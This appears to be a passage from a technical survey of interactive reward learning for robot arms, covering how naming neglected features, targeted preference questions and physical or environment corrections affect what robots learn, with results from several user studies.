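Naming a feature did change people's demonstrations. When the robot named distance to people, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much across participants as it did without guidance, and how upright they kept the mug varied 1.9 times as much. The other features also varied more when the robot named the laptop. People seem to have taken less care with the goals the robot didn't mention. A robot that treats such demonstrations as careful in every respect could lower its estimate of how much an upright mug matters, which may be why the unweighted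 results were negative.

People also varied more on the named feature. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others moved as far away as possible. The robot had named the feature without giving its current weight, so people couldn't tell whether it was staying too close or too far. A full feature subset would include the weight, as in "I have learned only a small penalty for being near the laptop", but the study didn't test this.

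Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions, probably because people moved the same arm through the same task each time. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred seeing the robot's route and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked the route said it gave them something concrete to fix.

### Directing attention during preference questions

The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the new demonstrations with questions in which a person picks the better of two routes. The robot discards its estimates of the weights for the features on its neglected list, so that its questions concentrate on those features. It can also tell the person which of them to focus on.

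In simulation, discarding the unreliable weights improved the learned reward over a standard method by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest improvement in the paper, 30.8 percent, comes from a single combination after four questions.

A separate group of 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions. Better-targeted questions and naming the feature each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Naming the feature also lowered workload from about 25 to about 17 points. People found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, though they didn't significantly prefer these conditions.

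Naming a feature worked less well in the simulations. With one neglected feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot can't learn how to balance the laptop against the other goals from answers about the laptop alone, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights shrink as the laptop's weight grows. The simulated person could also weigh every feature in every comparison, so a narrower question saved them no effort. Real people may benefit more, but one participant had a similar problem with balance and wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Ten questions may also have been too few for the decline to appear among participants.

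The lower workload is more relevant to long reward functions than the result with demonstrations, because someone comparing two routes on a screen can ignore features that don't matter for the question, while someone guiding an arm still has to move the whole arm.

### Correcting a part without understanding the whole

Participants in both studies improved the robot's reward function without seeing any of its weights. They knew what they wanted, and the robot told them which features needed attention. A request to focus on the laptop takes one sentence however many features the reward function has, so people who understand a long reward function less well may still be able to correct part of it.

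A teacher who corrects one feature still needs a second feature for comparison. Saying that occupied offices matter doesn't tell the delivery robot how much weight to give them. Showing it which detours to take around an occupied office narrows the weight down, but only relative to the penalty for each action. The smallest part of a reward function that someone can correct is therefore the ratio between two weights.

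A correction can also change features that the person meant to leave alone. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) studies people who push a robot arm to correct it. A push that brings a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. One version of the robot updated the weight of every feature that changed, while another updated only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with three features and an imprecise teacher, the second version needed corrections at an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for the first.

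In tests with real people, updating one weight at a time brought the robot closer to the intended reward when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height needed correcting, updating all the weights at once produced a more accurate height. The robot had to guess which feature each push was meant to correct, and naming the feature beforehand would reduce the guesswork.

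*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move the objects instead of correcting the robot's arm, while the robot repeats the same motion. Only the moved object can then explain the correction. In a test with a cup beside a laptop, none of the models learned that the laptop was what mattered when the researchers corrected the arm, but one did when they moved the laptop. The researchers made these corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether other people would find the method natural.

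None of this measures whether people understand the robot. Someone who has corrected the laptop weight may still be surprised by the robot's next route, which matters if their job is to supervise the robot.

### Weights that are confidently wrong

A robot can only ask about a weight it is uncertain about. In both user studies, the researchers supplied the correct feature to name, so the results show what happens once the right feature has been identified, but not how often the robot would identify it on its own.

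Suppose the intended penalty for passing an occupied office is 0.9, but every route the teacher demonstrates passes exactly one office because the only way out of the mail room leads past it. The number of offices passed varies less than in simulated routes from all over the building, so the robot infers that the teacher is controlling it carefully. It marks the feature as well taught and keeps the penalty it has learned, say 0.3. In the earlier example, the robot now takes the left route, past the office, and has no reason to ask about the feature.

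The opposite mistake, flagging a feature that the robot has already learned well from demonstrations, does less harm. This sometimes happened in the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot threw away good information and started from a worse position, but it could recover what it had lost from further answers.

A feature missing from the robot's list is even harder to handle. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even methods that track uncertainty fail here, because they estimate which of the robot's hypotheses is right without checking whether any of them is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person can teach the robot a new feature by guiding it from situations where the feature is strongly present to situations where it isn't, but someone first has to notice that the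 feature is missing.

Reward coaching has the reverse problem when the robot's own reward function is wrong, because the robot will treat a person's sensible choice as a gap in their knowledge and try to talk them out of it.

A direct display lets teachers look for gaps the robot hasn't detected, because it shows "office: −0.3" however confident the robot is in that weight. But checking every weight takes longer as the list grows. A robot could instead name the features it is uncertain about and add one weight it is confident in, choosing a different one each time. With eight features, two of them uncertain, the teacher would see the other six after six requests. None of these studies tested this combination.
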